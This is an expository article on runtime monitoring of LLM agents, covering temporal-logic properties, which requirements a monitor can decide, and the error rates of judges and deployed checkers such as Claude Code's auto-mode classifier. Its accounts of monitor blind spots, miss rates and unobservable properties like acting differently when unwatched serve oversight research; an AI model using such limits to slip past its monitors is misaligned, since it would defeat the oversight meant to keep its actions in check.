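# Which Properties of Stochastic AI Agents Can Be Monitored at Runtime

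## What is being monitored, and what counts as a verdict?

In runtime monitoring, a program watches a running system event by event and reports when its behaviour breaks or meets a stated requirement. The theory belongs to runtime verification, a branch of computer science that complements model checking. Model checking explores in advance every behaviour that a model of the system allows, whereas runtime verification can do without a model. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) distinguish white-box systems, whose model matches the implementation; gray-box systems, whose model leaves some behaviour open; and black-box systems, which an observer can study only through their executions.

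AI agents that run on large language models are near the black-box end. Such an agent may read mail, move money or edit files on someone's behalf, and nobody can list beforehand what it will do. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, and they report runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A monitor has only the finite behaviour recorded so far to work from. For some requirements, that behaviour can be enough to decide with certainty whether a run meets them. For others, the decision carries some chance of error, and for the rest no decision is possible. Sorting requirements this way needs exact definitions of a run, a requirement and a verdict.

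### An agent's run as a sequence of events

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, then samples the language model for a response. If the response is a message to the user, the turn ends. If the response requests a tool call, such as running a command, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and samples the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

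*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an assistant that handles a person's email and payments through tools such as send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount). Real products now resemble this assistant. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) compares two consumer agents that can access emails, logins and calendar events. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI's Dots keep working after the user leaves the chat and ask for approval before sensitive actions.

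A trajectory, or trace, is the sequence of observable events that an agent produces in one run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each event as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and agent, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning. The set of all possible events is called the alphabet, and a trajectory is a word over it. Bollig works with a finite alphabet, while Ray lets events carry data, such as addresses and amounts, which makes the alphabet infinite if there are infinitely many possible data values.

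A prefix is the finite initial part of a trajectory that the monitor has seen so far. In Codex, the model's input grows similarly, since each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. In long conversations, however, Codex replaces the accumulated input with a shorter list that represents it. A monitor that needs the whole prefix must therefore keep its own record.

The choice of alphabet limits which requirements a monitor can check. In one recorded run that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, the agent searched a database, read an entry, obtained confirmation to delete it, and deleted it. Their translation dropped the two harmless calls and kept two events, an approval and a destructive action, so the run satisfied a rule requiring approval before destruction. The recorded runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, contain no approval events. The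 approval condition could therefore never hold on those runs, and rules of the same form flagged every action of a risky type, including those the user had requested.

### Properties, monitors and verdicts

A property is the set of trajectories that count as acceptable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines properties this way over finite and infinite sequences together. Infinite trajectories are useful even for software that people eventually switch off, because an always-on assistant has no scheduled last event and a requirement such as "every payment is eventually confirmed" has no deadline. A run that stops can be treated as infinite by adding an "idle" event that repeats forever.

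A monitor is a program that reads growing prefixes and outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, define one as a pair of sets of finite sequences, those it accepts and those it rejects. Two conditions apply:

- no sequence belongs to both sets;
- if a sequence belongs to one of the sets, so does every extension of it.

A prefix in neither set gets the verdict "undecided". The second condition makes definite verdicts irrevocable.

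These conditions describe a monitor's form but do not ensure that its verdicts are correct. In Bollig's account, a monitor may output "satisfied" only if the property holds on every possible trajectory of the system that agrees with the observations so far, and "violated" only if the property fails on all of them. When the monitor sees every event, the prefixes that justify these verdicts are the good and bad prefixes, respectively. Verdicts do not need a separate rule to make them permanent, because further events can only remove trajectories from the set that agrees with the observations. If the property holds on every trajectory in that set, or fails on every one, the same is true of those that remain.

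"Undecided" therefore means that at least one of the trajectories still possible satisfies the property and at least one violates it. The verdict doesn't indicate how likely a violation is, so an agent one step from violating the property can get the same verdict as one that is behaving perfectly.

In one of Bollig's examples, the verdict depends on prior knowledge of the system. The system emits a routine event any number of times, then a single "recovered" or a single "error", and then only routine events forever. The property is that no error ever occurs. The verdict is "undecided" until one of these two events occurs. An error changes it to "violated", and "recovered" changes it to "satisfied", because this system never produces an error after recovering. If the monitor instead treats the system as a black box, the verdict stays "undecided" after "recovered", since an error might still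 follow. Classical runtime verification makes this black-box assumption that any event may follow any prefix.

### Randomness and nondeterminism

Two runs of the assistant can differ because the software sampled a different response from the language model, or because a different email arrived. Sampling is random in the strict sense that each possible response has a probability given the prompt, whether or not anyone has calculated it. The arrival of an email that tries to trick the assistant into a payment has no such probability, because someone chooses to send it, perhaps after studying how the assistant reacts. In runtime verification, "nondeterminism" means open choices of this second kind. Writers on agents often say "non-deterministic" when they mean random, as Kaptein and colleagues do when they define a call to a language model as a stochastic step.

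The distinction determines which statements about probability make sense. Suppose that the assistant leaks an address in 3% of the runs in which a malicious email arrives and never otherwise. The chance of a leak then depends on the environment. It is 3% if a malicious email arrives in every run, zero if none ever arrives, and somewhere in between if they arrive in some runs. Giving a single number requires an assumption about how often they arrive, but one can give the worst case, 3%, without it.

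Once every choice has a probability, the probability of a finite prefix is easy to compute. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) multiplies, over all steps, the probability that the agent picks its action by the probability that the environment moves to its next state. Suppose the assistant has just read an invoice. It requests a payment with probability 0.6, the bank accepts with probability 0.9, and the assistant then sends a confirmation with probability 0.8. The prefix "pay, accepted, confirm" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432.

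A single infinite trajectory usually has probability zero, so the probability of a set of infinite trajectories generally can't be found by adding up the probabilities of its members. Instead, the probability of each prefix is assigned to its cylinder, which is the set of all infinite trajectories that begin with that prefix. The prefix "pay, accepted, confirm" has probability 0.432, so the set of all infinite trajectories that begin with it also has probability 0.432. A standard theorem extends these probabilities, in exactly one way, to every set that can be built from cylinders by taking complements and countable unions.

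Aceto and colleagues work through an example in which the monitor sees only the events a system emits, not its internal states or the probabilities. From its starting state, the system emits *c* with probability 0.6. Otherwise it emits *a* and moves to one of two further states, with probability 0.2 for each. The next event is *a* with probability 0.5 in the first of these states and 0.3 in the second. The monitor accepts any run that begins with *c* or with two *a*s. No run does both, so the probability of acceptance is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.76.

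When no single prefix determines a set of trajectories, the set's probability is a limit. Suppose the assistant sends a confirmation at each step with probability 0.1, independently of earlier steps. The probability of no confirmation is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%, for the first 10 steps and about 0.5% for the first 50. This probability approaches zero as the number of steps grows, so "no confirmation ever" has probability zero, even though the alphabet permits trajectories without a confirmation.

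### Always, eventually, next

Linear temporal logic gives a compact notation for many properties. Its formulas describe positions in a trajectory, and three operators are used most often.

- **G** ("always") requires something at the present position and every later one. G(not delete) states that the assistant never deletes an email.
- **F** ("eventually") requires it at the present position or at some later one. F report states that the assistant sends its report sooner or later.
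- **X** ("next") requires it at the very next position. G(login → X check) states that the assistant checks the inbox immediately after each login.

Operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. Elkoussy and Perez give the example G(search → F cite), which means that a citation must eventually follow every search. GF check means that at every position the agent is checking its inbox or will check it later, so it checks infinitely many times. Swapping the operators gives FG idle, which means that from some position onwards the agent only idles.

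A deadline turns "eventually" into a finite list of alternatives. Bollig defines "within D steps" as now, or one step ahead, or two steps ahead, and so on up to D. For example, F≤2 confirm abbreviates "confirm, or X confirm, or XX confirm", where X means "at the next step".

Every such formula has a well-defined probability if the system's own probabilities are well defined. Aceto and colleagues prove this for the linear-time µ-calculus, a logic that can express everything these operators can.

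### False alarms, misses and likelihood ratios

A verdict in the sense above is never wrong if the assumptions about the system and the events hold. Many practical checkers lack this guarantee. For example, to check whether an email contains personal data, a monitor has to rely on a judge, which is a classifier or language model that estimates the answer and can be mistaken. In Ray's formulation, the judge computes a score and flags the action if the score reaches a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the judge flags, and the miss rate is the share of violations that it lets pass. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

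If a judge flags 20 of 1,000 harmless emails and 90 of 100 emails that contain personal data, its false-alarm rate is 2% and its miss rate is 10%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A flag has probability 0.90 if the email contains personal data and 0.02 if it does not, so its ratio is 45. The absence of a flag is evidence that the email is harmless, with a ratio of 0.10 to 0.98, or about one tenth. If several observations are independent under each hypothesis, their combined ratio is the product of the individual ratios.

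Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for the automatic checker in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checker had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 200 (0.83/0.004). This estimate is rough because, with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

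Even a ratio of 200 does not make a flag reliable by itself. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, and the checker flags 83 of them. It also flags about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in five flagged actions is dangerous.

A miss rate alone is not enough for such a calculation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which the checker blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and human testers caught 143, for miss rates of 11% and 86%. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the results give no false-alarm rate, and therefore no likelihood ratio, for either the checker or the testers.

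Error rates also need a unit, such as whole runs or single actions. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 29.3% of benign runs, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. These rates are per run, while the Claude Code figures are per action, so the two ratios do not measure the same thing. A checker has many more chances to raise a false alarm during a long run than on a single action.

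### Nine properties of an assistant

The email-and-payments assistant can now receive its requirements. The first three follow Ray's rules.

1. The assistant never sends personal data to an unapproved address.
2. It never exceeds a daily transfer cap.
3. It sends nothing after the user revokes its access: G(revoke → G not send).
4. Every payment is eventually confirmed: G(pay → F confirm).
5. Every payment is confirmed within ten steps: G(pay → F≤10 confirm).
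6. The assistant checks the inbox infinitely often: GF check.
7. At most 1% of its tasks fail.
8. It would act the same if nobody were watching.
9. It does not intend to deceive.

Several of these properties need more detail than their short wording gives. For the first, each email event has to carry a label indicating whether the body contains personal data, and something has to supply that label. Ray's cap in the second applies to the total that any one recipient gets in a day, so splitting a large transfer into small ones does not evade it. A trusted clock determines the day. The formulas for the fourth and fifth allow one confirmation to cover two payments in quick succession. If each payment must have its own confirmation, the events have to carry a payment number, and the fourth becomes: for every number n, G(pay(n) → F confirm(n)).

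The last three have no formula beside them. The seventh sets a limit of "at most 1%" on a proportion of tasks, and a task may span many events. The eighth compares what the assistant did with what it would have done in a run that never took place. The ninth concerns an intention, and the alphabet of tool calls, results and messages has no event for intentions.

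## Which properties can be decided from a finite prefix?

Under the black-box assumption, a monitor must allow for every continuation, however improbable, so whether it can ever reach a definite verdict depends only on the property.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

If the assistant must never delete an email, a prefix that contains a deletion is bad, because every continuation violates the property. The same prefix is good for the opposite property, that the assistant eventually deletes an email, because every continuation satisfies it. In general, a finite prefix u is bad for a property P if uw, the prefix followed by an infinite sequence w, is outside P for every w, and good if uw is in P for every w. The terms come from Kupferman and Vardi.

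Many prefixes are neither good nor bad, and some of them stay that way no matter which events follow. For example, the property X login ∨ GF check, where ∨ means "or", holds if the second event is a login or the assistant checks the inbox infinitely often. After one event the property is undecided, and a login would make the prefix good. If the second event is anything else, the property holds only if the assistant checks the inbox infinitely often, which no finite number of events can confirm or refute. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart called such a prefix ugly, meaning that none of its finite extensions is good or bad.

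A monitor with three outputs reports "undecided" both when a definite verdict is still possible and when the prefix is ugly, meaning that no continuation can lead to one. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, propose monitors that detect ugly prefixes and then stop, which frees memory and computing time. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it starts with a bad prefix, as with "never delete", and a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it starts with a good prefix, as with "eventually delete". Negating a property swaps its good and bad prefixes, so the negation of a safety property is a co-safety property, and vice versa.

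Alpern and Schneider, who gave safety its standard formal definition, also defined liveness. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every prefix can still be extended into an acceptable trajectory. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this result. For example, in "the assistant never deletes an email and eventually sends its report", never deleting an email is the safety part and eventually sending the report is the liveness part. In general, the safety part contains every trajectory that has no bad prefix. A monitor that looks for violations can check only the safety part.

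A monitor can reach a verdict on some liveness properties. F report is a liveness property because the report may always come later. It is also a co-safety property, so a monitor can output "satisfied" as soon as the agent sends the report.

### Classical monitorability

Pnueli and Zaks called a property monitorable after a prefix u if some finite continuation v makes uv good or bad. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart required this for every prefix, so a property is monitorable in the classical sense if it has no ugly prefixes.

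Every safety property meets this condition. Bollig gives a short proof, which starts from an arbitrary prefix u:

1. If every infinite continuation of u satisfies the property, u is already good.
2. Otherwise some infinite continuation w violates it. Because the property is a safety property, the trajectory uw has a bad prefix x.
3. If x is no longer than u, then u extends a bad prefix and is itself bad.
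4. If x is longer than u, then x consists of u and some finite continuation v, and uv is bad.

In each case, some finite continuation, possibly empty, determines the verdict. The proof for co-safety properties is the same with "good" and "bad" swapped.

Some monitorable properties belong to neither class. One example is F report ∨ G read, which holds if the assistant eventually sends a report or only ever reads. If the assistant writes one file and then only reads, it violates the property, but there is no bad prefix because a report could still have come at any point. If it reads forever from the start, it satisfies the property, but there is no good prefix because it could always have written a file and then never reported. Yet no prefix is ugly, because sending a report turns any prefix into a good one.

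Combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives monitorable properties. For "P and Q", any prefix can be extended until it is good or bad for P. If it is bad, "P and Q" is violated. If it is good, it can be extended further until it is good or bad for Q too, which decides "P and Q". This argument works for any finite number of properties but not for infinitely many. Amjad and colleagues point out that "at least n occurrences of an event" is monitorable for each n, but the conjunction of all these properties, "infinitely many occurrences", is not.

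### A monitor for "no send after revoke"

The third requirement on the assistant is G(revoke → G not send). Suppose each event is a revocation, a sent email or something else. One way to build the monitor is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into the condition the rest of the trajectory must meet.

The condition starts as the whole formula. Until the user revokes access, every event leaves it unchanged, even a send. A revocation adds the requirement "G not send". Any trajectory with no further sends also satisfies the original formula, so the combined condition simplifies to "G not send". After that, a send makes the condition false, and any other event leaves it unchanged. The monitor therefore needs three states.

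| State | Condition on the rest of the run | Output | After revoke | After send | After other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G(revoke → G not send) | undecided | B | A | A |
| B | G not send | undecided | B | C | B |
| C | false | violated | C | C | C |

On the events "send, revoke, other, send", the monitor passes through A, B, B and C, and outputs "violated" at the fourth event. No state in the table has the output "satisfied".

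Progression depends on good simplification. Amjad and colleagues give the example "X a or X not a", which is true of every trajectory. A simplifier that uses only the present step cannot detect this until one more event arrives, so its verdict comes late. Without simplification, the formula can also grow exponentially as rewriting continues.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart devised a general construction that computes all the states in advance. It uses Büchi automata, which are finite graphs that read infinite sequences and accept a sequence if some path for it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

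1. Translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some infinite sequence.
3. Make these the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite sequences. The automaton for the formula now accepts a prefix if some continuation satisfies the formula, and the automaton for the negation accepts it if some continuation violates the formula.
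4. Make both automata deterministic, by tracking the set of states that each could be in.
5. Run them side by side. If both accept the prefix, the output is "undecided". If only the automaton for the formula accepts, it is "satisfied", and if only the automaton for the negation accepts, it is "violated".

For the revocation rule, the automaton for the negation accepts every prefix, because any prefix can still be followed by a revocation and then a send. The result is again the three-state machine in the table.

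Step 1 can make the automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 4 can add a second exponential increase. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) confirms that monitors of at most doubly exponential size suffice and mentions some indication that no construction can guarantee smaller ones in general. Monitorability is easy to check once the monitor is built. The property is not monitorable exactly when some reachable "undecided" state has no path to a definite verdict.

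The complexity of deciding whether a formula is monitorable remains unsettled. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Bauer (2010) argued that polynomial memory is also enough, but Bollig (2026) gives only an exponential upper bound on the memory. Bauer's proof appears to have a gap. It uses a graph whose nodes record which parts of the formula must hold, and it assumes that if a formula is not monitorable, then a single node leaves every continuation possible. However, different continuations may need different nodes. For properties written as Büchi automata instead of formulas, the problem is known to be PSPACE-complete.

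### What a monitor guarantees

Classical monitorability requires only that, after every prefix, some finite continuation would settle the verdict. If an assistant goes ten years without deleting an email, the verdict on "never delete" is still "undecided", because the assistant could delete one tomorrow. The continuation that would settle the verdict may also never occur in practice. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* points out that any property becomes monitorable if one embeds it in a larger alphabet. For example, GF check is not monitorable. Suppose we add an event "meltdown" that the assistant never produces, and count every trajectory with a meltdown as a violation. A meltdown would settle the verdict after any prefix, so the enlarged property is monitorable, but on real runs its monitor outputs "undecided" forever.

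In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues respond by ranking properties by what their monitors guarantee. Each guarantee in the table includes the ones above it. The examples assume infinite trajectories, and each lacks the guarantee in the next row.

| Guarantee | What the monitor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never gives a wrong verdict | GF check |
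| Informative | Also reaches a verdict on at least one trajectory | X login ∨ GF check |
| Persistently informative | Can still reach a verdict after every prefix | F report ∨ G read |
| Partially complete | Detects every violation, or detects every satisfaction | G not delete |
| Complete | Reaches a verdict on every trajectory | X login |

Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a monitor that always outputs "undecided" is sound for every property. Sound monitors that are also persistently informative exist for exactly the classically monitorable properties, and sound monitors that are also partially complete exist for exactly the safety and co-safety properties.

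The choice of guarantee can matter in practice. In one example from Aceto and colleagues, a system must never fail and must eventually succeed. This property is persistently informative, because a failure at any time would reveal a violation. It is not partially complete, because no monitor can detect the violation if the system keeps recovering without ever failing or succeeding, and no monitor can confirm satisfaction if the system succeeds and then never fails. Aceto and colleagues suggest that such weak guarantees can be enough for catching bugs on a best-effort basis, but that checking untrusted input to a critical component requires a monitor that detects every violation.

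A complete monitor reaches a verdict on every trajectory after finitely many events, so the property must be both a safety and a co-safety property. If the alphabet is finite, the property can depend only on the first N events, for some N that is the same for all trajectories. Without such an N, there would be undecided prefixes of every length. These prefixes would form a tree with finitely many branches at each point, and by König's lemma the tree would contain an infinite path, which would be a trajectory that never gets a verdict. If the alphabet is infinite, there may be no such N. For example, if the first event contains a number n chosen by the user, "the assistant logs in at step n" is decided on every trajectory, but no single number of steps is enough for all of them.

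### A checked detector for multi-agent systems

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) presents monitors for one family of safety properties, with guarantees that a computer has checked down to the code. The paper models groups of agents that share memory and tools. In each operation, an agent reads some shared values, the language model generates a plan, and the agent writes its results. Generation can take seconds or minutes, and other agents may change the values in the meantime.

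In Khan's example, one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. While it does so, another agent changes the date to 21 June on the user's instructions. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. Khan calls this anomaly stale generation. The other three anomalies in the formal model involve changes in the set of available tools, work that depends on a plan another agent has retracted, and external effects that happen in the wrong order.

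Stale generation is well suited to monitoring because a finite log is enough to detect it. The log records what each operation read, when it read it, and what it wrote. When an operation commits, the detector can check whether another operation has written a different value to a cell since the first one read it. Because the log only grows, later events cannot erase the anomaly, so any log that contains a stale generation is a bad prefix for the property "no stale generation ever occurs".

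Khan wrote the detectors in Rust and used Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about Rust code, to prove them sound and complete for all four anomalies. Here "complete" means that the detectors find every anomaly in the log. They cannot establish that a running system will never have an anomaly, so in the terms of Aceto and colleagues they are partially complete.

The proofs assume that a language model's output is fully determined by its input. Some production systems approximate this by recording outputs and replaying them. Khan describes the detectors as a "soundness-only screen" outside such settings, so they are no longer guaranteed to find every anomaly. Anomalies are hard to define when generation is random, because an agent that read an old value might have written the same thing after reading the new one, and the log records only what it did write.

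Khan also ran the detector on 300 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found stale generation in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads. Khan had designed the workloads at the two extremes to produce low and high rates, so these figures test the detector's sensitivity and do not show how common the anomaly is in deployed systems. Preventing the anomaly by checking at commit time that nothing relevant had changed added about 8% to token use on one workload, while preventing it by locking the shared data multiplied token use by 1.6 to 2.3.

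### Why "eventually" and "infinitely often" can admit no verdict

Two of the assistant's requirements have no good or bad prefixes. One is "every payment is eventually confirmed", or G(pay → F confirm). After any prefix, the property holds if a confirmation follows and the assistant then idles forever, because that confirmation covers all earlier payments. It fails if another payment follows and the assistant then idles forever. Since both continuations are always possible, every prefix is ugly. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a property of this form "futile".

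GF check, the requirement that the assistant check the inbox infinitely often, can't be decided from a finite prefix for a similar reason. After any prefix, the assistant may check at every step afterward or never check again, so neither a million checks nor a million steps without one is evidence in the classical sense. The opposite property, that the assistant checks only finitely often, has no good or bad prefixes either.

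No single event can permanently satisfy these examples, whereas one report permanently satisfies F report. A confirmation satisfies the payment rule only until the next payment, and an inbox check does not reduce the number of checks still required.

### Deadlines and clocks

The fifth requirement, G(pay → F≤10 confirm), replaces "eventually" with "within ten steps". It is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, in which a payment is followed by ten events without a confirmation.

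The monitor for this property has only twelve states. One confirmation covers all earlier payments, so the monitor tracks only the oldest unconfirmed payment. It has one state for "nothing outstanding", ten for the number of steps left before that payment's deadline, and one for "violated". If each payment needs its own confirmation, the monitor must store the payment numbers and keep a separate countdown for each. At most ten countdowns are active at once, because each step contains at most one payment and each countdown lasts ten steps.

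The deadline, however, makes the fifth property stricter than the fourth, since a confirmation on the eleventh step satisfies only the fourth. In the earlier example, where each step brings a confirmation with probability 0.1, every payment is eventually confirmed, but about a third would miss a ten-step deadline. Almost none would miss a 50-step deadline, but the monitor would then take 50 steps to report a payment that is never confirmed. Even with the ten-step deadline, the monitor reports a missing confirmation only after the money has left the account, so it cannot replace a check before the payment.

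A monitor can detect a late confirmation only if someone has chosen a specific deadline. Consider the property that some number D exists such that every payment gets a confirmation within D steps. This property has no bad prefixes, because a larger D might still work however long a confirmation has taken so far. It has no good prefixes either, because the next payment may never get a confirmation.

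Another weakness of deadlines in steps is that they assume events keep arriving. If the assistant crashes right after a payment, the countdown stops and the monitor never reports a violation. A deadline in seconds avoids this if the monitor has a reliable clock. Grosen and colleagues study timed properties, where an observation consists of time-stamped events and the current time. In their example, *a* must occur within the first 10 time units and *b* must not occur within the first 20. Suppose *a* occurs at time 3 and *c* at time 7. The verdict at time 7 is "undecided". If no further events occur, it has become "satisfied" by time 22.

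Clocks also let a monitor report the minimum time until each verdict while the property is still undecided. Suppose *b* must occur between times 20 and 40, and the first event is an *a* at time 5.1. The monitor can report that "satisfied" is at least 14.9 time units away and "violated" at least 34.9. If both minimum times are infinite, further monitoring is useless.

Whether a program can tell in advance that a timed property is monitorable depends on how the property is specified. Grosen and colleagues use timed automata, which have clocks that they can test and reset. If the automaton is deterministic, so that each timed event leads to exactly one next state, a program can always decide monitorability. For nondeterministic timed Büchi automata, they prove that no program can do so in every case. A program can still compute the verdicts if it has one automaton for the property and another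 for its negation, even if both are nondeterministic. Properties in metric interval temporal logic, which attaches time windows to operators such as "eventually", meet this condition because a formula and its negation both translate into timed automata.

### Runs that end

Many agent tasks finish, and a visible end makes monitoring much easier. Suppose every run ends with an "end" event and a program can decide from the complete record whether the run was acceptable. A monitor can store the events, output "undecided" until the end, and then run this program. This monitor is sound and gives a definite verdict on every run, so every computable property of finished runs is completely monitorable. The useful question is then how early a monitor can give its verdict.

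The end of a run has to be visible to the monitor. In the setting of Aceto and colleagues, a run may stop at any point, but no event tells the monitor that it has stopped. Only two properties then have complete monitors, the one that every run satisfies and the one that no run satisfies. The proof uses the empty run, which stops before its first event. If the empty run satisfies the property, a complete monitor must accept it at once, and because verdicts are irrevocable, the monitor then also accepts every longer run. If the empty run violates the property, the monitor must reject every run for the same reason. An "end" event removes this problem because a run cannot continue after it.

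A sound monitor can give a verdict only once every possible way of finishing the run would lead to the same verdict. For "never delete", it can report a violation at the first deletion but can confirm satisfaction only at the end of the run. For "every payment is eventually confirmed", it usually can't give either verdict until the end. A limit on the length of a run can allow an earlier verdict. Suppose a run has at most 100 steps and each payment needs its own confirmation. If four payments are still unconfirmed after step 97, the run is certain to fail, because at most three confirmations can still arrive.

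An always-on assistant has no natural end, but its operator can divide its activity into days and require every payment to be confirmed by midnight. This is another deadline, with the same drawbacks. A payment made at 23:59 has one minute to be confirmed, while one made in the morning has most of the day.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart offered a different compromise, a monitor that gives provisional verdicts. Where a three-valued monitor would output "undecided", theirs judges the prefix as if the run had ended there and outputs "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". After a payment the rule about confirmations is presumably violated, and after the confirmation it is presumably satisfied. This tells a user which payments are still unconfirmed, but the verdicts are no longer irrevocable, and for a busy assistant they may change many times a day.

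### Five of the assistant's requirements

The table applies these results to requirements 2 to 6, assuming that the monitor sees every relevant event and that labels such as "payment" and "confirmation" are always correct.

| Requirement | Endless run that violates it | Endless run that satisfies it | Run with a visible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Daily transfer cap | Verdict at the transfer that exceeds the cap | Undecided forever | Satisfaction confirmed at the end |
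| 3. No send after revocation | Verdict at the first forbidden send | Undecided forever | Satisfaction confirmed at the end |
| 4. Every payment eventually confirmed | Undecided forever | Undecided forever | Settled by the end |
| 5. Every payment confirmed within ten steps | Verdict when a countdown runs out | Undecided forever | Settled by the end |
| 6. Inbox checked infinitely often | Undecided forever | Undecided forever | Violated by every run |

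The transfer cap is a safety property because every violation can be detected at the transfer that exceeds the cap. The monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and resets the totals at midnight. It has no fixed number of states, since amounts and recipients can take unlimited values, but it can still detect every violation. If the cap is restricted to a single day, it is completely monitorable, because a run that has stayed within the cap until midnight can no longer violate it.

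The fifth requirement needs a convention for runs that end during the countdown. If the assistant pays three steps before the end and no confirmation arrives, the countdown still has seven steps left. Treating the finished run as idle forever makes this a violation. An operator who considers the payment still in progress would have to write an exception into the rule.

The sixth requirement needs to be reworded in either setting, for example as "The assistant never goes more than 50 steps without checking the inbox." This version is a safety property, and its monitor only has to count the steps since the last check.

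## Does randomness make more properties monitorable?

The monitors so far have had to allow for continuations that a real assistant would almost never produce. For example, "Every payment is eventually confirmed" gets no verdict even if, as in the earlier example, each step brings a confirmation with probability 0.1 and the chance of a payment staying unconfirmed is zero. Aceto and colleagues proved that a monitor with no information about the system can't cover more properties even if its verdicts only have to be right in terms of probability.

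### Soundness and completeness in probability

The system in their theorem is a labelled Markov chain with a finite or countably infinite set of states. In each state, it picks an event and a next state with fixed probabilities. The monitor observes only the events and uses no randomness, so its probability of accepting is the probability that the chain emits a trajectory with an accepted prefix.

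Soundness and completeness for a property P become comparisons of probabilities, which must hold for every labelled Markov chain.

- A monitor is probabilistically sound if it accepts with at most the probability that P holds, and rejects with at most the probability that P fails.
- It is probabilistically satisfaction complete if it accepts with at least the probability that P holds.
- It is probabilistically violation complete if it rejects with at least the probability that P fails.

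A property is probabilistically fully monitorable if some monitor is sound and meets both completeness conditions. If a monitor is sound but meets only one of them, the property is probabilistically monitorable for satisfactions or for violations.

In the three-state example from the first section, the property is that a run does not begin with *b*, and that a first *a* is followed by another *a*. The monitor accepts runs that begin with *c* or *aa*, which happens with probability 0.76. This chain never begins with *b*, so the property fails only on runs that begin with *ab*, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or *ac*, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. It therefore holds with probability 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, the same as the probability of acceptance. If the monitor also rejects runs that begin with *b*, *ab* or *ac*, it is complete in both directions.

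A monitor can be wrong even if, on one chain, it accepts with the same probability that the property holds. Suppose a chain begins with *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5, and the property is "the run begins with *a*". A monitor that accepts exactly the runs beginning with *b* also accepts with probability 0.5, but it is wrong on every run. The probabilities differ on a chain that begins with *b* 90% of the time, where the monitor accepts with probability 0.9 and the property holds with probability 0.1.

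### The equivalence theorem

Aceto and colleagues proved that a monitor is probabilistically sound exactly when it is sound in the ordinary sense, and that the same equivalence holds for each kind of completeness. Ordinary soundness implies probabilistic soundness because, if every accepted trajectory satisfies P, the set of accepted trajectories lies inside P and cannot have a higher probability than P on any chain.

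For the other direction, suppose the monitor is unsound because it accepts some trajectory t that violates P.

1. Write t as a sequence of events a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on.
2. Build a chain with one state for each position, which emits the event at that position and moves to the next state with probability 1.
3. This chain emits t and nothing else, so the monitor accepts with probability 1 while P holds with probability 0.
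4. The monitor is therefore not probabilistically sound.

The same argument covers wrong rejections. In the completeness case, t is a trajectory that satisfies P but that the monitor never accepts, so acceptance has probability 0 while P has probability 1.

This chain can need infinitely many states, but when a finite automaton can describe P, an unsound monitor also fails on a chain with finitely many states, which is arguably a fairer test for real software. In an earlier draft of the paper, Achilleos, Anastasiadi and colleagues chose t to be a violating continuation that eventually repeats the same cycle of events forever. For such a P, this continuation exists whenever the monitor wrongly accepts a prefix, and a finite chain can emit it.

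For example, a monitor for "the assistant checks the inbox infinitely often" could output "violated" after 1,000 steps without a check. This verdict is wrong if the assistant idles for 1,000 steps and then checks at every step. On a chain that produces only this trajectory, the monitor outputs "violated" with probability 1, although the property is violated with probability 0.

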